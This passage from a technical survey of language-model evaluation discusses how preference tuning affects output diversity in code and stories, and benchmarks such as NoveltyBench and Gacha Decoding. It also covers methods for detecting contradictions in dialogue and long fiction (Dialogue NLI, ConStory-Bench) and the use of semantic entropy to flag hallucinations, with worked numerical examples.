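The study compared base, supervised and preference-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 at two sizes, 7 or 8 billion parameters and 70 billion. Some of the preference-tuned models were trained with reinforcement learning and others with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Each model wrote 32 programs per task under each of three prompt styles.

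The table shows how preference-tuned models differed from supervised ones. The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, and the researchers count anything beyond 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Share of valid programs | +0.97 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 |
| Variety of wording | −0.83 |
| Variety of code structure | −1.30 |
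| Embedding distance | −1.86 |
| Variety of meaning among valid programs only | −1.31 |

The preference-tuned models wrote more uniform code and had more duplicates among their valid programs. They still produced more distinct working programs because many more of their programs ran. In a workshop abstract, Shypula and colleagues attribute the gain to the number of high-quality outputs, not to greater variety among them.

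Preference tuning with reinforcement learning had a very large effect on effective semantic diversity compared with supervised training (+2.49), while the effect of DPO was small and not statistically significant (+0.39).

Kirk et al. and Shypula et al. can therefore both be right. Embedding distance over all outputs fell in both studies, and the result reversed only when the measure combined variety with the number of usable outputs.

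### What tuning did to stories

For stories, the researchers used 100 creative-writing prompts. The table shows raw scores from their appendix for the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, prompted without examples. Tulu 3 is a family of models that other researchers built from Llama 3.1, and Llama 3.1 Instruct is Meta's own preference-tuned version. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Quality | Dissimilarity | Effective semantic diversity |
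|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32 | 70 | 9.9 |
| Tulu 3, supervised | 59 | 60 | 19.8 |
| Tulu 3, DPO | 89 | 31 | 18.1 |
| Tulu 3, reinforcement learning | 91 | 25 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 37 | 48 | 6.0 |

The three Tulu models score about twice as high as the base model but are nearly tied with each other. Preference tuning raised quality and reduced dissimilarity by amounts that almost cancel out. Multiplying the square of average quality by average dissimilarity gives roughly 0.59² × 0.60 ≈ 0.21 for the supervised model and 0.91² × 0.25 ≈ 0.21 for the one trained with reinforcement learning. The paper reports a large advantage for preference tuning over supervised tuning on stories, with an effect size of 1.54 in its statistical tests. This advantage does not appear in the raw scores, and the supervised versions of Llama 3.1 did slightly better on average over the three prompt styles.

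Llama 3.1 Instruct did worse than the base model because its stories were less varied and the judge rated them only a little higher.

The story results also depend on the judge much more than the program results do. The formula multiplies the two quality scores, so if a judge overrates the polished style of tuned models, the error counts twice. The tuned models' stories, unlike their programs, had more varied wording than the base model's, but the judge found them much more alike in content.

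### How much of the lost variety was errors

If tuning removes wrong answers, diversity should fall even when the model can still give just as many right ones. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much of the drop in diversity has this cause. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3, a model family with a published version from each training stage. On six tasks with checkable answers, they calculated embedding distance over all answers and then over only the correct ones. The table gives the share of the drop in diversity that remained among correct answers.

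| Task | Drop that remained |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements | 83% |
| Maths problems, three sets | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, almost all of the lost diversity was among incorrect outputs, but on instruction-following tasks, most of it was among good ones. How much of the drop is harmless therefore depends on the task.

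Training greatly reduced the diversity of stories, which have no correct answers to separate out. The base model's 16 stories per prompt had a Vendi score of 6.9, or about seven distinct kinds of story, compared with about 2.6 after training. A model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The trained models also used more varied wording, so a count of n-grams would have shown an increase in diversity.

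In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity more than preference tuning with DPO did. Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of the model, one trained to reason step by step before answering and one trained to answer directly. In the reasoning version, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO removed another 4%. In the direct version, the two stages removed 38% and 23%. The reasoning version had learned from answers by only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues think this narrow source explains the early drop. The two versions ended up about equally diverse, with the reasoning version keeping 34% of the base model's diversity and the direct version keeping 38%.

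Any comparison that starts from a supervised model, as Kirk and colleagues' did, leaves out whatever variety the model lost during supervised training.

### NoveltyBench: distinct answers and useful answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tests models that people already use. (This Zhang did not write the likelihood-trap study or the one on commonsense sentences.) The benchmark has 100 prompts that the researchers wrote, such as "What's the best car to get in 2023?", and 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1.

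Two answers count as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names counts as the same answer. The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs by this rule and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. The paper reports 79% accuracy on the remaining 100, although its appendix gives 71%. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. The distinct score is the number of groups, from 1 to 10.

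The distinct score ignores quality, so the benchmark also has a utility score. It models a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability p:

utility = ((1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ.

Here k is the number of answers, uᵢ is the quality of answer i from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 if it repeats one. The researchers set p to 0.8. Suppose a model gives three answers with qualities 8, 8 and 6, and the second repeats the first. The sum is 8 + 0 + 0.64 × 6 = 11.84, and the utility is 4.9. If the second answer had been new, the utility would have been 7.5.

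A reward model supplied the quality scores. Five of the 20 models show how the two scores can disagree:

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the Llama models tested, came first on distinct answers but fifteenth on utility because many of its answers were poor. Gemma 2 2B came first on utility, so a small model can still have an advantage after correcting for quality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came last on both measures.

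To compare models with people, eight of the paper's authors answered the 100 prompts they had written. When asked for the best car, they named eight different ones, from a Honda Civic to a Volvo XC90. All five of the GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. With eight answers per prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro all gave less varied answers than the authors did. The gap would probably be larger with a broader group of people, since the authors all worked or studied at one university.

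All three models reached roughly the human level of diversity when they were asked for a different answer with their earlier ones still in the conversation. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro then scored above the human baseline on utility. Rewording the prompt or telling the model to be original helped only slightly. The models could evidently produce other answers, but rarely did so without their earlier ones in the conversation.

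### Gacha Decoding

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, turned this ability into a general method. Its name comes from vending machines that dispense random toys. For each response, the method works as follows:

1. The model lists the decisions that will shape the response. For a story, these might be the setting, the main character and the point of view.
2. For the first decision, the model lists several different options, and a random number generator outside the model picks one, with equal chances for each.
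3. The model lists options for the next decision in light of the choices so far, and the generator picks again. This continues until every decision has a value.
4. The model proposes several complete plans that fit these choices, the generator picks one, and the model writes the response.

A story about a dog might be set in ancient Rome, and the options for the dog's role would then include some that make sense only there. A few options per decision therefore multiply into a very large number of plans.

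To measure diversity, the researchers kept only responses whose quality exceeded 95% of the average that the same model reached on the same prompt with ordinary sampling. They then calculated the Vendi score of the responses that remained. Model judges rated quality in all three main tests:

- **Chat.** The prompts came from Infinity-Chat, the collection behind the Artificial Hivemind study. The judge decided whether each answer was valid, and the Vendi score used embeddings of the answers.
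- **Stories.** The judge scored each story from 0 to 20. The researchers labeled eight features of each story, such as premise, setting, tone and resolution, and averaged the Vendi scores for the eight.
- **Images.** The model expanded a short request into a detailed caption, and an image generator drew it. The judge checked the picture against the original request, and the Vendi score used embeddings of the pictures.

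The table gives the filtered Vendi scores for 128 responses per prompt. GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Model and method | Chat | Stories | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, temperature 1 | 2.41 | 5.25 | 4.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, temperature 5 with top-k at 20 | 2.15 | 0.03 | 4.99 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Gacha Decoding | 10.08 | 9.44 | 9.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, choosing from its own lists | 5.34 | 6.75 | 5.46 |
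| Claude Opus 4.8, Gacha Decoding | 10.61 | 10.08 | 8.21 |

The filter worked as intended at temperature 5. The average Vendi score was 0.03, and since any set with at least one text scores 1 or more, the filter must have rejected every story for nearly every prompt. The fourth row shows why the method needs outside randomness. When Claude Opus 4.8 chose from its own lists, it tended to pick options near the middle, and its diversity on chat fell by half.

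With 256 responses per chat prompt, Gacha Decoding gave Claude Opus 4.8 7.1 times the diversity of ordinary sampling. The paper's headline figure is 11 times fewer responses than the best earlier method, which asks the model to answer as different people. But asking for a list of varied answers did better than that method, and Gacha Decoding needed 4.7 times fewer responses than lists, or about 55 instead of 256. These figures count finished responses. Each Gacha response also requires the model to write out the options for every decision, so the reduction in computation is smaller.

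Across five Qwen 3.5 models, Gacha Decoding's outputs became more diverse on all three tests as the models got better at following instructions, while ordinary sampling became less diverse on chat and images. Gacha Decoding stayed diverse even with greedy decoding, because its randomness comes from outside the model.

### How the threshold can change a ranking

The Mara example used a threshold of 6. Other thresholds give different winners:

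| Minimum quality | Base: different plots | Tuned: different plots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 |

The base model has more diversity among its good outputs when the quality threshold is low, the tuned model has more at middle thresholds, and the base model has more again at 8. This is because nine of the tuned model's ten outputs score between 6 and 8, while the base model's scores range from 1 to 9. A novelist who wants one excellent idea and doesn't mind reading bad ones might prefer the base model, but a service that shows every output to customers needs the tuned one.

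A quality threshold can also create a trend in diversity. The filtered diversity of the Qwen models' ordinary stories rose with model size, while their unfiltered diversity stayed flat, at 5.85 for the smallest model and 5.79 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Geng and colleagues point out that the whole increase came from better quality, which let more stories pass the threshold.

Their threshold is also relative, at 95% of each model's average score. If one model's stories average 8 out of 20 and another's average 15, stories must exceed 7.6 for the first model and 14.25 for the second. This is fair for comparing two methods on one model, but the filtered scores of different models reflect different standards.

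Scores without a quality threshold have a similar setting, such as p in NoveltyBench, which determines how much later answers count. At p = 0, only the first answer counts, and the larger Llama and Gemma models do better than the smaller ones. As p rises, the larger models lose utility faster because their answers repeat more. Zhang and colleagues plotted utility over a range of p, and an evaluator who uses a quality threshold can similarly report diversity at several thresholds.

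## Contradictions inside long stories

A story can pass a quality threshold and still contradict itself. Researchers first developed ways to detect contradictions in chatbot conversations, which are short enough to check sentence by sentence.

### Contradiction checks for chatbots

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The hypothesis is an entailment if it follows from the premise, a contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral otherwise. For example, if the premise is "Mara has two sisters", then "Mara has a sister" is an entailment, "Mara plays the piano" is neutral and "Mara is an only child" is a contradiction.

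Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, treated chatbot consistency as an NLI problem. They started from conversations in which each speaker had a persona, a short list of facts such as owning a dog. Crowd workers reduced each persona sentence to a triple, for example (I, have pet, dog). Two sentences with the same triple counted as an entailment. The researchers made contradictions by changing one part of a triple, such as "like" to "dislike" or three sisters to four. The Dialogue NLI dataset has 310,110 training pairs. Its definition of contradiction is looser than the logical one, since "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" also count as a contradiction.

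An NLI model trained on this dataset labelled 86% of the test pairs correctly. The same kind of model trained on image captions labelled only 46% correctly, so a contradiction detector may work poorly on a type of text it was not trained on.

The researchers then used an NLI model to correct a chatbot that picked its replies from a list. Any reply that contradicted the persona lost points in proportion to the NLI model's confidence. Raters marked 25% of the original chatbot's replies as contradictions and 16% of the corrected one's, after an adjustment for how strict each rater was. Without the adjustment, the shares were 23% and 19%. Each version was tested in only 100 conversations, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

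Li, Roller and colleagues used Dialogue NLI to train a model with a penalty on contradicting sentences, which raised selection accuracy. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while that of ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) noted in *I like fish, especially dolphins* that this result was about probabilities and that the study did not count contradictions in the model's own replies.

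Nie and colleagues built a dataset called DECODE to train detectors that could count contradictions. Crowd workers continued 17,713 conversations so that the last message contradicted something said earlier, and marked the earlier messages involved. The researchers added an equal number of consistent conversations. For a more realistic test, they collected 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half of which ended with the chatbot contradicting itself. In one, the chatbot said it was a stay-at-home mom and then that it had no kids yet.

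Nie and colleagues compared two types of detector. One processes the whole conversation at once. The other pairs the last message with each earlier message from the same speaker and takes the highest probability of contradiction. If the probabilities for three earlier messages are 0.02, 0.91 and 0.10, the conversation scores 0.91. The pairwise detector performed better on the chatbot conversations, but it leaves out the other speaker's messages. If someone answers "Yes" to "Are you married?" and later claims to have always been single, the detector compares that claim with "Yes" alone, which doesn't show the contradiction.

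Later research with these datasets has focused on keeping chatbots in character, according to *MoCoRP* (2025), a paper on persona-based dialogue. Checking every pair of sentences is less practical for stories than for short dialogues. A 10,000-word story with 15 words per sentence has about 670 sentences and more than 220,000 pairs. A detector that wrongly flagged one pair in a hundred would report over 2,000 false contradictions.

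### ConStory-Bench and its checker

Li, Guo and colleagues published ConStory-Bench, a test of consistency in long stories, in March 2026. Its 2,000 prompts ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The researchers had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, write the prompts from stories in seven public collections. Of the prompts, 751 give only a minimal plot idea, 432 supply an opening to continue, 422 supply an outline to expand, and 395 supply a beginning and an ending to connect.

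The benchmark divides errors into five categories and 19 subtypes:

| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Conflicting dates, conflicting durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, broken causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterization | Faulty memories, implausible knowledge, fluctuating skills, forgotten abilities |
| World and setting | Broken rules of the world, broken social norms, shifting geography |
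| Factual detail | Changes in appearance, names or quantities |
| Narrative and style | Shifts in perspective, tone or style |

Some of these are not strictly contradictions. An abandoned plot element is an omission, and a sudden change of tone is closer to a quality problem.

A program called ConStory-Checker looks for the errors, with o4-mini as the judge. Suppose that Mara's key is brass in the opening and solid silver twenty pages later. The checker works in four stages:

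1. **Extraction.** For each category, a separate prompt has o4-mini pick out passages that might conflict. The prompt for factual detail should pick out both descriptions of the key.
2. **Pairing.** The judge compares the extracted passages and labels each pair as consistent or contradictory.
3. **Evidence.** For each contradiction, the judge records the two quotations, their positions, the type of error and an explanation.
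4. **Report.** The program saves these records in a standard format, so that a person can look up every reported error.

The first stage avoids comparing every pair of sentences, but the later stages cannot recover a passage that it misses. The judge also has to connect passages that are far apart. The average distance between the original fact and the conflicting passage was 31% of the story for contradictions in geography, or about 2,800 words in a story of 9,000, and 5% for shifts in perspective.

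### Errors per 10,000 words and the group rank

A longer story has more room for errors, so Li, Guo and colleagues use consistency error density (CED), the number of errors per 10,000 words. For a story with e errors and w words, it is

CED = e / (w / 10,000),

and a model's score is the average over its stories. The second measure, group relative rank (GRR), starts from a score for each story,

Q = w / (1 + e).

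The evaluator ranks all models by Q on the same prompt, with 1 as the best rank, and averages each model's ranks over the prompts. Lower is better for both measures. These are five of the systems tested:

| System | Errors per story | Words per story | CED | GRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 0.09 | 9,050 | 0.113 | 3.05 |
| GPT-4o-1120 | 0.09 | 1,241 | 0.711 | 17.59 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.18 | 4,949 | 0.528 | 8.45 |
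| Grok-4 | 0.19 | 2,765 | 0.670 | 13.38 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.53 | 13,393 | 0.669 | 5.45 |

GPT-5-Reasoning and GPT-4o-1120 made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were about seven times as long, so its error density was about a sixth of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's stories were far shorter than requested, so its score does not show how consistent it would be over 9,000 words.

Dividing the average number of errors by the average length gives 0.099 for GPT-5 and 0.725 for GPT-4o. These differ slightly from the published densities because the paper calculates a density for each story and then averages them, which gives short stories as much weight as long ones. For example, if one story has one error in 10,000 words and another has one error in 2,000 words, their densities are 1 and 5 errors per 10,000 words, which average 3. Together they have two errors in 12,000 words, a density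 of 1.67.

Rounding in the published figures could explain GPT-4o's difference but not GPT-5's. GPT-5's average is higher than the pooled figure because its shorter stories had a higher error density. The difference can be large. For LongWriter-Zero, a model trained to write very long texts, the pooled density is about 0.40, while the published figure is 0.669. Li, Guo and colleagues pool the stories in their appendix's worked example and get 1.83, where their formula would give 1.43.

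CED gives every error-free story a score of zero, regardless of length. The group rank separates an error-free story of 800 words from one of 8,000, because Q equals the word count when there are no errors. But it can also favor length over consistency. A 12,000-word story with one error has a Q of 6,000 and beats a flawless story of 5,000 words. This is why LongWriter-Zero ranks ahead of GLM-4.6 despite a higher error density. *When Stories Evolve* (2026), a benchmark for stories that unfold over many steps, has separate scores for how much of the planned story a model produced and how consistent the story is.

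Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, found that the benchmark's released code counts errors as the number of the 19 subtypes that occur at least once in a story. If a character's eyes change colour five times, that is one error. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), which also used the official checker, describes the count in the same way. When Wan and Chen instead counted every reported contradiction in stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the error density rose from 6.2 to 9.3.

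### How reliable the checker is

To test the checker, Li, Guo and colleagues had a Qwen model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 in each category. Two professional web novelists looked for the same errors. Recall is the share of planted errors that the checker or a novelist found, and precision is the share of reported errors that were planted.

| Category | Checker's precision | Checker's recall | Writers' average recall |
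|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization | 0.960 | 0.605 | 0.242 |
| Factual detail | 0.845 | 0.625 | 0.068 |
| Timeline and plot | 0.816 | 0.600 | 0.203 |
| World and setting | 0.912 | 0.570 | 0.090 |
| Narrative and style | 0.921 | 0.350 | 0.090 |
| All | 0.884 | 0.550 | 0.139 |

The checker reported 622 errors, of which 550 were planted. According to the paper's text, the writers found 171 errors, or 17.1%, but its table gives an average of 13.9%. By either figure, the checker found more than three times as many errors as the writers did.

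This is a weak comparison with careful human readers. The writers earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, which is less than five minutes per story at eight hours a day. The result still shows that a quick human read is a poor substitute for the checker.

The checker's figures may not carry over to ordinary stories either. The planted stories had five errors each, while the checker reported an error in only about one in eleven of GPT-5's stories. When errors are that rare, a few false alarms can make up a large share of the reported errors. Deliberate errors may also be easier to find than accidental ones, which would make recall look better than it is. But some of the 72 reports counted as false may have been accidental errors by the Qwen model.

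Li, Guo and colleagues print one detected error from each of five categories, and three of them may not be errors. In one, a narrator has been hitchhiking "since I was twenty-one, a full decade before the millennium turned" and later says it has been about six years. The checker took the first statement to mean ten years of hitchhiking, but it could mean that the narrator started in 1990, which would make six years correct in 1996. In another, an opera house is a ruin in one passage and full of life in another, but the second passage describes a particular night and could be a flashback. The third is a shift from the third person to the first, but a first-person narrator could have written both sentences.

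The checker also cannot tell a deliberate twist from a mistake, as the researchers acknowledge. If Mara throws the key into the harbour and later takes it from her pocket, the author may have forgotten the harbour or may be about to reveal a second key. The checker could report several errors in an excellent story with an unreliable narrator. The published results include no stories by human authors, so they don't show how many errors the checker would report in a good novel.

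### Density can fall as stories get longer

In ConStory-Bench, the number of errors rose roughly in proportion to length, which would keep the error density about constant. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with the same checker, using 20 prompts for each minimum length of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. Between the 3,000-word and 12,000-word minimums, the density fell for seven of the nine models that wrote without extra tools. The table shows four of the nine, with error counts calculated from the published densities and lengths.

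| Model | CED at 3,000 words | CED at 12,000 words | Errors in 20 stories at 3,000 words | Errors in 20 stories at 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-Fast | 1.39 | 0.41 | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.47 | 0.37 | 3 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 | 8 |

The longer stories contained more errors in every row. Error density still fell for the first three models, because their text grew about fourfold and their errors grew by less than that.

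One extra error in the 20 shortest stories changes the average density by about 0.16, as much as Qwen3.5-Plus's whole score. Li, Yang and colleagues mention the small sample and differences between models as possible reasons for the pattern. They also note that a long story that stays coherent has a lower error density because its few errors are spread over more text.

The checker's counting method could also lower the density, because it counts each error subtype only once, however long the story is. The judge may also overlook more contradictions in longer texts. Wan and Chen attribute a fall in density in much longer stories to missed contradictions, not better writing. When the judge processed each story whole, the density for an early version of their writing system fell by roughly 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again between 50,000 and 100,000.

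They solve this by having the judge look for errors in a stretch of similar length every time. They insert a marker about 10,000 words before the end of the story. The judge reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker, but it can use the whole story as evidence. In a 100,000-word story of 40 chapters, this means checking the last four chapters against everything before them. The resulting densities are more comparable across lengths, but they cover only the end of each story, and the judge still has to draw on far more text in the longest ones.

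### Newer models and writing systems

*MUSE* (2026) tested newer models on 38 ConStory-Bench prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. It compared stories written from a single prompt with stories from its own system, also named MUSE, which plans a story, writes each scene in a separate session, then revises. The table also gives the same judge's quality scores, out of 100, on WritingBench, a separate set of writing prompts.

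| Model | CED, single prompt | CED, MUSE | Quality, single prompt | Quality, MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.520 | 1.247 | 86.8 | 88.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.199 | 0.245 | 86.1 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.193 | 1.650 | 81.8 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.067 | 2.117 | 83.0 | 89.2 |

GPT-5.5 made very few errors when it wrote from a single prompt. Its error density of 0.067 corresponds to two or three errors in all 38 stories, if the stories were about 9,000 words long. The MUSE system improved quality with every model but also raised the error density, most of all for GPT-5.5. Four older multi-stage systems had lower quality and a higher error density than a single prompt, with densities of up to 13.4.

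A likely reason is that each scene's writer in MUSE receives only selected earlier material, so a detail outside the selection can change. Other systems reduce the problem by keeping a record of the story so far. Wan and Chen's system maintains a list of each character's current state, past events and promises the plot has yet to fulfil. On 10,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reduced the density from 6.2 to 4.5. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it reduced the density from 5.4 to 4.9, but a simple running summary reduced it slightly more, to 4.6.

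Scores from different papers are not comparable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 6.2 at about 9,400 words in Wan and Chen's test and 0.66 at about 12,100 words in the ConWriter test. Much of this tenfold gap probably comes from the judging, since Wan and Chen changed the judge's instructions. For the same reason, GPT-5.6 Luna's 5.4 and GPT-5.5's 0.067 do not show that the newer model is less consistent.

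### Token entropy where stories go wrong

Random sampling is a plausible cause of contradictions because it sometimes picks an unlikely word. Li, Guo and colleagues looked for a link by measuring token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They compared the entropy of passages containing errors with that of the whole text for two open Qwen3 models, with temperature 0.7, top-k 20 and top-p 0.95.

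| Model | Average entropy, whole text | Average entropy, passages with errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.14 bits | 1.28 bits | +12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.07 bits | 1.28 bits | +19% |

The average probability of the models' chosen tokens was also lower in the passages with errors, by 5% and 8%. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that a system can use entropy as an early warning and check its text when entropy rises above a threshold.

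The comparison shows that errors tend to occur where these two models are less certain. It doesn't show that randomness caused them, because all the stories used the same decoding settings. Suppose a story has said that Dorian's eyes are blue, and the model reaches "his eyes were" again. Three possible sets of probabilities lead to different results:

| Probability of "blue" | Probability of "green" | Entropy | Chance of a contradiction, sampling | Chance of a contradiction, greedy |
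|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 1% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 bits | 40% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.47 bits | 90% | 100% |

In the second row, sampling causes the contradiction, and greedy decoding would prevent it. In the third row, the model fails to account for the earlier fact, and greedy decoding makes the error certain. The uncertainty in the second row may also be a sign that the model only partly accounts for the fact, since a model that fully accounted for it would look more like the first row.

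The baseline is another problem. Passages with errors contain many names, numbers, dates and descriptions, which are harder to predict than the ordinary words that make up much of a story. Their entropy might be higher even if they were correct. A fairer baseline would be correct passages of the same kind, such as a second mention of blue eyes that agrees with the first. The averages also don't show how many correct passages an entropy threshold would flag.

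ConWriter uses uncertainty as Li, Guo and colleagues suggest, to decide which sentences of a scene to check and repair first. When Li, Yang and colleagues removed this part of the system, the error density for DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 0.13 to 0.55. This supports using uncertainty to locate errors, but the evidence is limited because there were 20 stories per version, and the stories written without the uncertainty signal were twice as long. Also, when token probabilities are unavailable, the system estimates uncertainty from word variety and punctuation, which do not measure entropy.

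An evaluator could directly test how randomness in sampling affects contradictions by counting them in one model's stories at several temperatures and with greedy decoding. The stories would need to be of similar length, and the evaluator would have to exclude repetitive loops, since text that repeats one sentence has little chance to contradict itself.

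## When variation between answers is diversity and when it is inconsistency

Ten stories about Mara's brass key can differ on what it opens, but ten customers who ask a shop's chatbot about its Saturday hours should get the same answer. Evaluators can measure the variation with the same formula in both cases, but high variation is desirable only in the stories.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to find answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. They call these confabulations. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes answered KRAS G12D.

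Their method samples ten answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers share a group if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" go together. Semantic entropy is then

−Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of group c. When a model's token probabilities are unavailable, p(c) is simply the share of answers in the group, and this version worked about as well.

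The researchers tested how well semantic entropy predicted mistakes by six models on five sets of questions. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from exact wordings, which counts paraphrases as disagreement.

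Grouping can be too strict. A model gave the launch date of a BSkyB television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others. These answers agree, but the method put them in different groups and flagged a confabulation.

The method also misses self-consistent errors, since ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues did not aim to detect these errors, but these errors are common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all samples agree, the answer is wrong nearly half the time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions about popular misconceptions and found an AUROC of only 0.58.

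Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers in about 12% of its hallucinations on one dataset. They trained three small models on several paraphrased answers to each question, then trained them to prefer varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. Averaged over the three models and three question sets, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.71 to 0.76. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.74, so only about half the gain came from the varied wording. The training made the models' answers differ in meaning mainly when the models were wrong, which made those errors easier to detect.

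### GroupEval's diversity score

GroupEval is the scoring method that *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* introduced in September 2026. After the judge has sorted a group of outputs into kinds, a program calculates

diversity = 10 × (V/n) × (−Σ pₖ log pₖ) / log n,

where n is the number of outputs, V is the number of valid ones and pₖ is the share of the valid outputs that are of kind k. Dividing by log n puts the score on a scale from 0 to 10. The factor V/n lowers it for unusable text. Eight valid outputs split evenly between two kinds score 3.33, and so do eight outputs of which four are invalid and the other four are all different.

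The paper proves that a score that grades several outputs together is necessary. Perplexity and the entropy of a text's word use both grade one output at a time. For any two such scores, a generator that writes only two different texts can reach the best possible trade-off. A generator's result on each score is an average over its outputs, so mixing two texts in different proportions gives every point on the straight line between them, and the best trade-offs lie on such lines. Eight outputs from this generator could score at most 3.33 on GroupEval.

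In one comparison, the diffusion model DiDi-Instruct had a perplexity 4.6 times lower than that of MDLM, an older model. The judge rated their quality as equal, and MDLM scored 2.6 points higher on diversity. DiDi-Instruct often repeated fluent passages, which may explain its low perplexity. The kinds and quality scores come from model judges, and the paper says that thorough human checks would help.

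### The same ten answers read twice

Suppose that ten answers to each of two prompts fall into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Answers in the group | When does the shop close on Saturday? | What does Mara's key open? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | At five | The cellar, where she finds a piano |
| 3 | At six | A trunk full of letters |
| 2 | At four | A neighbour's boathouse |
| 1 | It doesn't open on Saturday | Nothing, so she sells it |

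The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.28 nats. The maximum for ten answers is log 10 = 2.30, so if every answer is valid, the GroupEval diversity is 10 × 1.28/2.30 = 5.6.

For the shop, an entropy of 1.28 is a sign of inconsistency, because only one closing time can be right and at least six of the ten answers are therefore wrong. For the stories, the same entropy is moderate, and a novelist might want to raise it. The exponential of 1.28 is 3.6, so the ten stories are only as diverse as a set divided evenly among fewer than four plots.

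If the last answer is gibberish, the two methods differ. Semantic entropy stays at 1.28 because the gibberish forms its own group, which is reasonable for a method meant to detect signs of trouble. GroupEval drops the invalid answer, and its score falls to 4.1.

I grouped the answers in both columns of the example by common sense, but each method has its own rule for what counts as the same answer, and neither rule works well on the other method's prompt. GroupEval treats texts that follow one template with different names or details as the same kind, so it might put all the closing times in one group and score them 0. Two-way entailment would probably put every story in a group of its own, because one story rarely implies another. Even ten versions of the piano story would then get the maximum entropy.

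Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, kept the entailment rule but reversed the interpretation, counting high semantic entropy as creativity. They sampled ten possible next steps at each stage of a task, such as solving a practical problem with everyday objects. Three annotators compared the breadth of ideas from three models on 50 such problems. Semantic entropy agreed with their judgments at a kappa of 0.56, against 0.49 for cosine similarity and 0.35 for Self-BLEU. Entailment suits these short steps better than it would suit whole stories. Tan and colleagues judged separately whether the final solutions worked, because irrelevant ideas can also raise entropy.

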